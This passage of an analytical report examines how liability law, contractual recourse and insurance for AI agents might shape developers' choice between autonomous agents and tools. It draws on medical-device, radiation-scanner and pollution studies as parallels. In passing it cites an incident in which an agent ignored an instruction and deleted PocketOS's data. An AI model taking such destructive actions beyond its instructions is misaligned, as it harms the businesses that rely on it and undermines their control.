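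Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead shield a developer from civil claims over errors its system made while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish details of how the system works and where it fails. The professional would remain liable, with no liable developer to claim against. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, that arrangement encourages experts to check the AI's answers but gives a developer no reason to improve accuracy that customers can't observe. The disclosure requirement might partly make up for this by telling customers more about where the system fails.

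Not all developers oppose new liability. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Whether forced recourse would change what developers build

A legislature can void a contract clause, but the developer can still raise its price. In the earlier example of an agent worth 100 that causes expected harm of 20, the deployer pays 80 if it expects to bear all the claims. If a law made the developer bear half of them, the deployer would pay 90 and the developer would lose 10 in claims, which would still leave the developer with 80. Mandatory recourse therefore mainly changes the price when deployers know the risk and can pay for it.

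The mandate has more effect when deployers cannot see how safe an agent is. In the earlier example, the agent's expected harm is 35, and a hidden fix costing 4 would halve it. The developer makes the fix only if it bears at least 23% of the claims, because with a smaller share the fix saves it less than 4. The developer's alternative is the tool from the same example, which earns it 68 however the claims are divided.

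| Share of claims the developer bears | What the fix saves it | Does it make the fix? | What it keeps from the agent | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No | 65 | Tool |
| 4% | 0.7 | No | 65 | Tool |
| 25% | 4.4 | Yes | 78.5 | Agent |
| 50% | 8.75 | Yes | 78.5 | Agent |

The 4% row matches the share of a $5 million loss that a typical liability cap returned to the developer in the earlier example. Raising the share to 25% makes the agent safer and also leads the developer to sell the agent instead of the tool. A law that forced costs back to developers could therefore favour agents, because deployers would no longer have to assume the worst about the agents' safety. Mandatory recourse intended to steer research towards tools might instead steer it towards agents.

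In this example, the developer earns 10.5 more when it bears a quarter of the claims, so it should offer to do so without a mandate, as developers did with copyright. Developers have not made this offer, which suggests that something in the example is unrealistic. Deployers may underestimate the harm, in which case they would not pay extra for the promise. Working out which company caused each accident may also cost too much, or the available fixes may not work well enough. Mandatory recourse would help with the first problem but do little about the other two, and it might add legal costs.

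If deployers can pay only a quarter of the claims, joint and several liability makes the developer pay the rest, much as Hay and Spier recommended. The developer would then make the fix and keep 78.5, which is still more than the tool would earn. Without joint and several liability, it could sell the unfixed agent for 91.25 and ignore most of the harm. The developer would switch to the tool only if it had no cheap way to make the agent safer. It could seek contribution from the deployer, but would recover very little because the deployer is insolvent.

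There is also a good case for leaving much of the liability with deployers. Herbosch accepts that developers are usually best placed to make an AI system safer, but argues that users should answer for their own decisions when they understand the risks. One example is a doctor who relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate. Holding the developer responsible for that choice could discourage it from releasing an imperfect but useful tool. Herbosch would give users more responsibility the better able they are to make an informed decision about using the system.

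Deployers of agents often have that ability only in part. PocketOS could have restricted what its access token allowed, but it could not have known how often the model would ignore an instruction. Recourse based on each company's contribution to the loss fits this situation better than making either pay for everything. But it also requires the most evidence, and someone has to pay experts to reconstruct what the agent did, so few deployers would pursue it over a loss of a few thousand dollars.

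### How liability can discourage developers from looking for risks

Developers might respond to liability by learning less about their own models. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that investigates a danger creates evidence that lawyers can use against it. Its test results may help a victim prove what caused the harm. They may also show that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Careful testing can help the company show that it acted reasonably, but the records still give claimants more evidence. Regulators can demand tests and disclosure from makers of many other dangerous products, and Ramakrishnan argues that the lack of a comparable regime for AI makes the problem worse.

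Even under strict liability, a developer would have an incentive to avoid producing evidence that its model caused the harm, and it would still fear punitive damages. Ramakrishnan applies this to open-weight models. A developer that hosts its own model can keep logs that might link the model to a cyberattack. If it lets people download the model instead, victims may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Strict liability could therefore encourage the riskier form of release. Under a negligence rule, the developer would at least have to worry that a jury would find the release careless.

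This concern also applies to deployer liability once deployers can recover from developers. A developer that expects its customers to sue it for contribution has the same reason to avoid creating incriminating records as one that expects victims to sue. The model bill could strengthen this effect because it lets courts assign a larger share of liability to a company with better access to information about the AI model's risks. A developer might then prefer not to study risks it doesn't have to study, or not to share its findings with customers.

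The Future of Life Institute's bill includes some protection against this. It would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have counted against the developer. Poor testing would itself count towards a finding that the model was defective. These rules increase a developer's legal risk if it skips the expected tests. They are less useful for risks that nobody has yet thought to test for, where discovery depends most on a developer's curiosity.

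Very large accidents create a separate problem, because no recourse rule can make a developer pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
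|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The last two columns follow from Ramakrishnan's figures. A developer that can lose only $5 billion chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer more reason to be careful, since a careful developer may owe nothing. This holds if courts require the advanced programme, because $50 million is less than $60 million. If they require the comprehensive one, the developer is better off choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy.

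Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harms, disclose them or hire independent auditors, and could make directors personally liable after some catastrophes. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability could fully correct these incentives, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking that they do. Such a requirement would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, where there is no deployer to sue and no sale that could give rise to product liability.

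## Insurance and business demand for agents

A deployer that cannot recover a loss from the developer may still be able to insure against it. An insurer with many customers could learn which agents cause the most claims and charge businesses higher premiums for using them, which would give developers a reason to build safer agents. So far, American insurers have mostly tried to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and only a few specialists sell separate cover. Businesses have kept adopting AI anyway, and many of those that hold back cite legal concerns as one of several reasons.

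### Exclusions from ordinary business policies

Commercial general liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits a wrong such as defamation in its advertising. Many American insurers take their wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO's exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three forms of exclusion. The broadest removes all three kinds of cover for harm arising out of generative AI, another removes only the cover for advertising and similar injuries, and the third applies to products and finished work.

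These forms treat agents and tools alike, so a business does not improve its coverage under them by choosing a drafting assistant over an autonomous agent. Their definition, reproduced in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses. According to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job.

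The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a wider exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation might be enough to lose cover, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative-AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there had been none. The count overstates the change, because an insurer that files the same form in 40 states adds 40 records. Regulators have rarely objected. CSIS cites a news report that they approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* put approvals at 41% and rejections below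 1% by late April. The two approval figures may be compatible, since many of the filings in the Big "I" count were probably still pending.

Insurers do not always use the exclusions they file. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own, and a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Insurers that exclude AI also risk losing customers to those that don't. Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh had warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

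Even before the new exclusions, general liability policies often would not have paid for an agent's mistakes. They generally don't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's, and ISO has spent two decades removing digital losses like PocketOS's from its standard forms. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* explains that insurance for technology errors protects companies that sell technology, so it probably won't pay when a business uses someone else's agent. Cyber policies concentrate on data breaches and network security. Many deployers were therefore already uninsured against ordinary agent mistakes.

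When an older policy covers an agent, it usually does so by accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from policies that weren't designed to cover them. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, notes that AIUC has a commercial interest in the growth of specialist cover. A business with accidental cover has little reason to look for a safer agent if its insurer doesn't charge extra for the risk.

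Businesses may lose coverage for large losses first. In the April count, about 40% of the generative-AI exclusions applied to umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a company's main policy has run out. A deployer could then still be insured against small claims but have to pay a very large one from its own assets, if it has enough.

ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI. If insurers excluded agents but kept covering tools, deployers would have a direct insurance reason to prefer tools. Some insurers' own definitions of excluded AI already include autonomous agents, but they also include language models and image generators, so tools lose cover as well.

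### Policies written for AI

CSIS and Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, describe a small market for policies that explicitly cover AI.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than promised | Insurer and customer agree on an accuracy or error target |
| Armilla | Hallucinations, poor performance and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
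| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million, with an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium-sized and large deployers |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

AXA XL's condition excludes the typical deployer, which rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Munich Re's approach suits a system with one measurable job, such as the mortgage-screening tool whose performance the company insures. An agent that does something different every day has no single error rate for the insurer and the policyholder to agree on. This kind of insurance might therefore be easier to get for narrow tools, which would give their developers a small commercial advantage.

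Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 policies and exclusions. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53% of the cases where their public position was known. The researchers treat this figure as an upper bound because they relied largely on public descriptions, and the contracts may cover less.

A $50 million limit would cover the $5 million loss in the earlier example. But if one fault in a model caused that loss at each of 1,000 deployers, the total would be $5 billion. Insurers rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time, but a few developers supply the models behind many agents. Leung and colleagues found no public product that deals with this risk across many policyholders. An insurer worried about it might charge more to cover agents that use the most popular models, however safe those models were.

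Few deployers have bought any of these policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, says most companies have no AI-specific policy (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Honigman also describes uptake as limited.

### How premiums could change an agent's design

How insurance affects developers depends on what raises or lowers the premium. In the earlier example, an agent is worth 100 and has expected harm of 35, a hidden fix costs 4 and halves that harm, and a tool is worth 70 and has expected harm of 2. The table shows what the developer keeps from each product, leaving out insurers' own costs.

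| Insurance available to the deployer | Agent without fix | Agent with fix | Tool | What the developer sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy covers AI at no extra charge | 100 | 96 | 70 | Agent without fix |
| Premium of 35 for using any AI | 65 | 61 | 35 | Agent without fix |
| AI excluded, deployer can pay all claims | 65 | 61 | 68 | Tool |
| AI excluded, deployer can pay a quarter | 91.25 | 87.25 | 69.5 | Agent without fix |
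| Premium of 35 for any agent and 2 for any tool | 65 | 61 | 68 | Tool |
| Premium equals each product's expected claims | 65 | 78.5 | 68 | Agent with fix |

Only the last arrangement rewards the developer for the fix, because the insurer can see it and lowers the premium. The deployer only has to notice that one agent costs less to insure than another, and does not need to understand the safety work.

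A blanket exclusion leaves the deployer to bear the risk with no help in assessing it. As the third and fourth rows show, exclusions could push large companies towards tools but have little effect on small companies that cannot pay the claims against them.

Premiums based on autonomy alone would favour tools over agents, even among small deployers, provided that they bought the insurance. Premiums based on each model's safety would let developers keep selling agents by making them safer, so pricing by autonomy alone is more likely to steer research away from agents.

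It is unclear whether any insurer already sets premiums according to an agent's model, developer or degree of autonomy. Leung and colleagues conclude that the prices of current public products do not appear to depend on how a customer configures an agent, such as whether it can read private data, receive material from strangers and send messages outside the company. Specialist insurers seldom publish their pricing methods, so some may consider these details without disclosing it.

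A few insurers already collect the kind of information they would need to assess the risks of AI agents. Beazley asks about a customer's AI governance before it offers cover. Armilla has evaluated more than 500 AI systems, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. AIUC's standard combines existing risk frameworks with requirements specific to agents that an auditor can check (Fortune, 2025). A trusted audit against such a standard could help deployers recognise safer agents, and in De Chiara and colleagues' model, that ability is enough to make developers invest in accuracy.

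AIUC's known customers include ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that sells to other businesses. A certificate and an insurance policy can help such a company persuade cautious buyers. However, the pressure from buyers falls first on the company that sells the finished agent. A company like Cursor might pass an audit by adding its own controls, and the audit would then affect the developer of the underlying model only if it influenced which model the company chose.

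Insurers generally know far too little to price coverage for AI agents precisely. A mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, quoted by CSIS, found that underwriters collected little data on how customers used AI. Even an insurer that tested an agent in January might be covering a different model by June. Developers also withhold some of their most capable models from the public, so outsiders can't test them.

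Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS describes research by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability insurers to do no better with AI safety.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on basic requirements such as multi-factor authentication. An insurer can also test an AI system by attacking it, which is much cheaper than waiting for accidents. Trout adds that even crude premiums can discourage overuse of a risky technology if they rise with use. This is plausible, but such premiums would lead a developer to sell less of everything without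 giving it a particular reason to change its designs. Trout now works for AIUC but did the research before taking that job.

Insurers could also sue developers to recover costs. An insurer that has paid a deployer's claim can usually take over the deployer's right to recover from others. But it gets only the rights the deployer had, so the developer's liability cap would normally still apply.

### Legal worries and actual adoption

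The best business statistics on this question come from Europe and cover AI in general rather than agents. In 2025, 53.61% of EU firms that had considered AI but were not using it gave a lack of clarity about the legal consequences as a reason, according to BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, which draws on data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Firms could give several reasons, and 70.31% cited a lack of expertise, 52.72% cited data protection and privacy, and only 17.79% said that AI would not be useful to them. The survey covers firms with at least ten employees.

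The German statistical office, Destatis, asked much the same question in 2024. Its *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025) shows that 58% of firms that had considered AI but were not yet using it cited unclear legal implications. The share was the same among firms with 250 or more employees. Large firms can afford lawyers, so the worry does not seem to come only from a lack of legal advice.

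These percentages describe a small group. BCCI also reports that only 11.1% of EU firms had considered AI without adopting it, so those citing legal uncertainty made up about 6% of all firms. Euronews (2026), using a separate analysis of Eurostat data, gives 7.51%. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 13.48% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. That one-year increase was about as large as the group that cited legal uncertainty.

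Many of these firms would probably not have bought AI even if the law had been clear. Of the firms that had considered AI, 70.31% lacked expertise, so at most 29.69%, or 3.3% of all EU firms, could have had the expertise but worried about the law. If firms without expertise would have stayed out anyway, clearer law could have added at most one new AI user for every six existing ones. The effect on revenue could be larger or smaller, because a bank may spend as much on AI as thousands of small firms.

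Differences between countries also suggest that EU-wide legal rules are not the main obstacle to AI adoption. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5.2% of Romanian ones, although the AI Act applies in both countries. Countries differ in their liability laws, but also in their firms' size, money and skills. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* gives more weight to capital and skills than to regulation.

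A business that worries about the legal consequences of AI may be thinking of copyright, employment law or the AI Act rather than paying damages. The question also goes only to firms that don't use AI, so it leaves out firms that use a chatbot but have decided not to let an agent make payments. That decision matters most for the choice between agents and tools. Since agents can do more damage on their own, liability may well discourage their use more than it discourages the use of AI in general.

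Another survey suggests that businesses would rather insure the risk than avoid it. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS reports that more than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. A company that spends $100,000 a year on insurance would pay $10,000 more at a 10% increase. If it also paid $200,000 a year for an agent, the extra cover would add 5% to the agent's cost, which is probably not enough to make it choose a tool instead. However, the survey recorded only what buyers said they would pay, and few companies have bought the policies on offer.

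### Four ways for a customer to respond

A deployer worried about liability can refuse to buy an agent, buy one and require human approval, pay for safety features, or buy one and accept the risk. These responses affect the developer differently.

Businesses put the most pressure on developers to build tools when they refuse to buy agents and buy tools instead. A bank that rejects an agent and subscribes to a drafting assistant moves revenue from one kind of product to the other. If the bank buys nothing and waits a year, the developer may conclude that a more reliable agent would have won the sale. Eurostat's figures show why firms don't use AI, but not which products they would buy.

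Requiring human approval usually pushes developers towards more controllable agents. Customers still pay for an agent, but they value one that stops before irreversible actions and explains those actions clearly. Because approval takes time, developers also have a reason to study which steps need a person's attention. If customers insisted on checking every step, long autonomous runs would lose most of their value, and a tool might serve just as well as an agent.

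Developers have the clearest reason to make agents more controllable when customers pay for safety features, such as detailed logs, tighter permissions or independent audits. Insurers can strengthen this demand. Speakers in the Big "I" account of the April filings expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that customers disclose and auditors can check. But if a deployer buys monitoring software from another company, the developer earns nothing from the demand for safety and may leave the work to others.

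Customers who buy agents anyway, as many seem to, do not push developers' research in either direction. Eastland describes Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines using agents and other AI tools in a growing range of operations. Rosanes cites a survey by the software company ServiceTitan in which the share of American contractors reporting a measurable business impact from AI rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. Insurers were adding AI exclusions to contractors' policies during this period. But the contractors mostly used AI for estimates and bids, and they may not have known about the exclusions.

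Three of the four responses leave the developer selling agents, so worries about liability could be widespread and still do little to increase demand for tools. No survey discussed here measures how many deployers choose each response. Stated worries also don't establish that developers lose sales, since a firm can tick "legal consequences" on a survey and still buy an agent the following month.

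Legal risk is also hard to separate from other reasons for caution. An agent that might delete a customer's records is unreliable and insecure, and it could also lead to a lawsuit. A business that rejected the agent for these reasons might still reject it even if the business could not be sued. PocketOS had good reason to fear such an agent even without any liability, because it lost its own data.

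Because the insurance exclusions took effect at different times in different states, researchers could compare agent purchases by similar businesses that lost AI cover earlier or later. Both groups would be buying the same agents, with the same faults, so a difference in purchases would be easier to attribute to liability. Researchers would have to account for insurers applying exclusions first to the customers they considered riskiest, and the comparison would work only if the businesses knew their cover had changed.

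## Natural experiments in medicine and other industries

Economists have used difference-in-differences studies in medicine, where patients can sue doctors for harm done with devices that other people invented. Such a study compares how much an outcome changes in two groups, only one of which experiences an event such as a change in the law. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the event, provided that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

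### Limits on doctors' liability

A doctor who uses a medical device is in much the same position as a business that deploys an AI agent, and the device's maker is like the AI developer. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) studied what happened to the invention of medical devices when US states reduced doctors' liability by capping non-economic damages, which compensate patients for pain, suffering and other non-financial harm. These damages typically make up a substantial share of an award.

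The study covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1985 to 2005, when 25 states changed their rules. Sixteen introduced a cap and kept it, while nine reversed their policy at least once, sometimes because a court struck the cap down. Galasso and Luo counted medical-device patents by application year and the first inventor's home state, and compared states that had changed their rules with states that had not.

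Medical device patenting was about 14% lower when a cap on malpractice damages was in force. The median state without a cap produced 28 device patents a year, so a cap would have meant about four fewer. Reducing the liability of doctors who use the devices therefore seems to have reduced invention, although critics of malpractice lawsuits usually predict the opposite.

Several checks support this reading. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments hardly changed, so the capped states were probably not becoming less inventive in general. When Texas and Ohio removed their caps, device patenting there rose relative to similar states. But in the six capped states with the most device patents, the difference became noticeable only after five or six years.

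The fall came in the specialties where patients sue most often. The percentages below follow from Galasso and Luo's estimates.

| Field of the patent | Change in patenting under a cap | Doctors who face a claim each year |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | −17% | About 20% |
| Orthopaedics | −17% | About 20% |
| Optics | −1% (could be chance) | Under 3% |
| Dentistry | +6% (could be chance) | Under 3% |

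Galasso and Luo also sorted the patents into five groups by how often later patents cited them, a rough measure of their value. Patenting fell in the middle three groups, and fell most in the second-most-cited group. They found no clear effect on the least-cited or most-cited patents. But the margin of error for the most-cited group runs from a fall of about 36% to a rise of about 10%, so a large effect on the most important inventions remains possible.

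### Defensive purchasing

Liability can make doctors avoid a risky new device, but it can also make them buy a device that protects them from lawsuits, which Galasso and Luo call defensive adoption. Insurance usually pays the damages in a malpractice case, but the doctor still loses time and reputation. Galasso and Luo cite research showing that the average American doctor spends more than four years of a 40-year career with an unresolved malpractice claim.

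In the model, a doctor values a device at its benefit to the patient minus the expected cost of a dispute. In an example with invented numbers, a bad outcome costs the doctor 400 before a cap and 200 after it.

| Device | Benefit to the patient | Chance of a bad outcome | Value to the doctor before the cap | Value to the doctor after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing device | 60 | 5% | 40 | 50 |
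| New device, safer but less useful | 50 | 1% | 46 | 48 |
| New device, more useful but riskier | 70 | 9% | 34 | 52 |

Before the cap, the doctor prefers the safer new device to the existing one, so its inventor can charge up to 6 for the improvement, while the riskier device has no buyers. The cap makes the doctor prefer the riskier device, and the safer one is no longer worth developing. Liability therefore rewards some inventions and discourages others, and its effect on total innovation depends on which kind inventors are more likely to come up with.

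If the existing device is very risky, most new ideas will be safer, so more liability will tend to encourage invention. This could explain why caps reduced patenting in surgery but not in dentistry, as well as the results for the most and least valuable patents. Doctors ignore a device that does little for patients, whatever the law. Among the most useful devices, a cap helps the risky ones and hurts the safe ones, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

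There is some direct evidence that liability affects doctors' choices. Avraham and Schanzenbach, cited by Galasso and Luo, found that the share of heart-attack patients receiving angioplasty fell by about two percentage points after states capped damages. The share receiving bypass surgery, which is more invasive, rose by about half a point.

An AI agent resembles the riskier device in the table, and a tool resembles the safer one. However, a business could buy an agent defensively if the agent were more reliable than its staff. Defensive purchasing could also increase sales of approval software and monitoring systems, which make it easier to keep using agents.

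### Which inventors responded

The 14% fall would be stronger evidence of transmission if it had appeared among companies in other states that sell to doctors in the capped states. A device company in Minnesota can sell to surgeons in Texas, so it should respond to Texas law as well as Minnesota's. Galasso and Luo looked for effects of caps in other states, giving more weight to states with more doctors, and found almost none. That test is not very sensitive, because a fall in national demand would affect inventors everywhere, and a comparison between states removes anything that affects them all equally.

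Galasso and Luo attribute the local effect mainly to the fact that many doctors are inventors. Between 1990 and 1996, about 19% of device patents listed a doctor among the inventors. In states with caps, these patents were about 35% less common. Other device patents were about 19% less common, but that difference could be due to chance.

Some of the effect may therefore have come from doctors who were inventors themselves and responded to the change in their own liability, without any pressure passing to separate developers. The closest equivalent in AI is a bank or hospital that builds its own safeguards around a model. Galasso and Luo suggest that other inventors near the affected doctors may also have understood those doctors' needs better. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the same response from a developer with customers worldwide.

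The caps may also have reduced device makers' own liability, because most of them applied to injury claims in general. Galasso and Luo argue that federal law already protected makers of devices reviewed by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from claims under state law. However, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) explains that the extent of this protection was unclear until 2008, when the Supreme Court confirmed it for devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Most devices go through a lighter review. Some companies may therefore have done less safety research because they themselves faced smaller claims.

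Three states, Alaska, Montana and Nevada, capped damages only for malpractice, which reduced doctors' liability without changing that of device makers. These states would have been the most informative about deployer liability, but three are too few for a reliable estimate. Galasso and Luo's overall result was much the same when they left these states out.

### When suppliers refused to sell

In the late 1980s, surgeons found that jaw-joint implants made by Vitek were breaking up inside patients. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont's total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

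DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Many of the rest demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer could afford to honour them.

Galasso and Luo (2022) measured the consequences in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits, so that the results would reflect the shortage of materials more than the failures of those products. In their 2019 draft, implant patenting after 1990 was 36% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with other devices. Patenting fell more among American companies than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside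 the United States.

The suppliers' own research did not change noticeably. Patenting on the affected polymers did not fall, even at DuPont, because suppliers sold the same materials to much larger industries. In 1998 Congress protected material suppliers that take no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years, though implant makers had also found other suppliers by then.

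This case is a warning about rules that make an AI developer pay when a deployer cannot. A developer that earned 1% of its revenue from medical companies but faced most of its claims over their products could stop serving them. Its research would continue as before, but start-ups building medical products would lose access to its models. Google Cloud's ban on using its agents for high-risk activities is a milder version of the same response. Galasso and Luo mention AI and robotics as fields where this could happen, because small companies do much of the inventing and harm is hard to predict.

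The comparison works less well for agents as a whole. Implants were a negligible part of DuPont's business, whereas agents are among the leading developers' main products. A developer would lose far more by withdrawing agents from every customer than by refusing a few dangerous uses.

### Lawsuits against device makers

Galasso and Luo's 2024 study covers 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, totaling more than 215,000 cases. Because these lawsuits targeted the manufacturers directly, the study is evidence of how companies change their research when they are certain to bear the cost of liability, but not of whether liability on the businesses that use a product affects its maker's research.

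A company facing a mass lawsuit was about 40% less likely in any given year to apply to the FDA for approval of a new product in the same category as the one being litigated. Litigation lasted about seven years on average. Competitors in that category also applied less often, but the effect was about half as large. Galasso and Luo found no decline in other product categories, even closely related ones, and the sued companies' applications recovered in about the second year after the litigation ended.

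The sued companies did not slow their patenting, and during the litigation a larger share of their patents were about safety, although this share later returned to its previous level. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of the reported problems with products launched during or after a lawsuit. Without sales figures, Galasso and Luo couldn't calculate how often each device injured someone, so this is only indirect evidence that the products were safer.

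Part of the delay may have been tactical. A plaintiff's lawyer can present a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective, so defence lawyers advise caution about changing a product during a case. An AI developer might similarly hesitate to release a safer agent while customers were suing over the old one. A seven-year delay would matter more in AI, where many generations of models are released in that time.

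Lawsuits also depended on public information. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers report problems through a system closed to the public, which received 5.8 million reports. Only public reports made litigation more likely. If deployers and developers don't disclose agents' failures, liability may have little effect even where the law is strict.

Overall, direct liability delayed products and shifted some research towards safety, but it did not lead the companies to abandon the technology. A developer that pays only a fraction of its customers' liability would presumably have less reason to abandon it.

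### A hospital's mistake and safer scanners

In October 2009, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. The hospital had changed the scanner's settings to get better images of blood flow. The FDA later found overdoses at other hospitals but concluded that the manufacturers had not broken its rules. Like the deployer of a misconfigured agent, the hospital had caused harm with another company's product.

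*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) exam
ined the industry's response by comparing patents on controlling or reducing radiation with patents on other features of the same kinds of machine. After 2010, radiation-safety patents were about 110% more common than they would have been if both types had followed the same trend. Some of that difference could reflect companies moving researchers away from other features. Comparisons with different kinds of device gave estimated increases of 36% to 87%.

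Many of the inventions were modest, such as alerts that warn an operator about a high dose. Others required a larger change, as when manufacturers revived an old image-reconstruction method that was slower and gave poorer pictures but needed much less radiation. Customers supported this shift by performing fewer high-radiation scans and replacing their CT scanners sooner.

Hospitals could have switched to MRI or ultrasound, which do not use ionizing radiation. Patenting in those fields rose by only about 10%. Galasso and Luo infer that making radiation devices safer was more profitable than developing alternatives. But the percentages exaggerate the contrast. There were only 234 radiation-safety patents in the 11-year period, so a 10% increase in a larger field could represent as many inventions.

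Of these studies, this one is the closest parallel to the choice between agents and tools. A safer CT scanner is like an agent with better controls, and an MRI machine is like a different product that avoids the danger. Most of the measured shift was towards safer versions of the existing technology. But the accidents increased fear of radiation without changing liability law, so the study shows how makers respond to worried customers and cannot isolate the effect of lawsuits.

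### Moving risk to companies that cannot pay

Companies can also respond to liability by giving dangerous work to a small firm with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries where workers may become ill many years after exposure to a hazard. A large company that outsources this work protects its own assets from lawsuits, and the small firm may have closed before anyone sues.

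Ringleb and Wiggins used regressions to study where small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980, while liability rules were changing. They linked those changes to substantial differences in the entry of small corporations into risky sectors. This pattern is consistent with larger firms giving dangerous work to small ones to escape liability, but it does not prove that they did so.

Later evidence is mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares pollution across states as they adopted different liability laws. Strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in the riskier processes, but they did not necessarily grow in number. Avoiding liability by leaving risky work to small firms may therefore weaken the effect of liability without cancelling it.

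*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides a more precise test. American law can require a company to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for those on the government's priority list. Until 1998, courts in some parts of the country held a parent company responsible for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court limited this responsibility to parents that had directly operated the site.

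The decision gave parent companies more protection only in regions that had used the broader rule. Akey and Appel compared plants there with plants in regions where a narrow rule already applied. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies, with an average of about three subsidiary plants per parent.

| Outcome in the newly protected regions | Change relative to other regions |
|---|---|
| Toxic pollution of the ground | Up 5–9% over five years |
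| Changes to production that reduce pollution | Down 15–17% |
| Output and employment | No clear change |

The increase in pollution came mostly from subsidiaries in weaker financial condition, which were most likely to leave their parent companies to pay. Weaker liability led the companies to do less to prevent pollution, but they produced about as much as before. The equivalent for an AI developer would be investing less in safety without changing the product.

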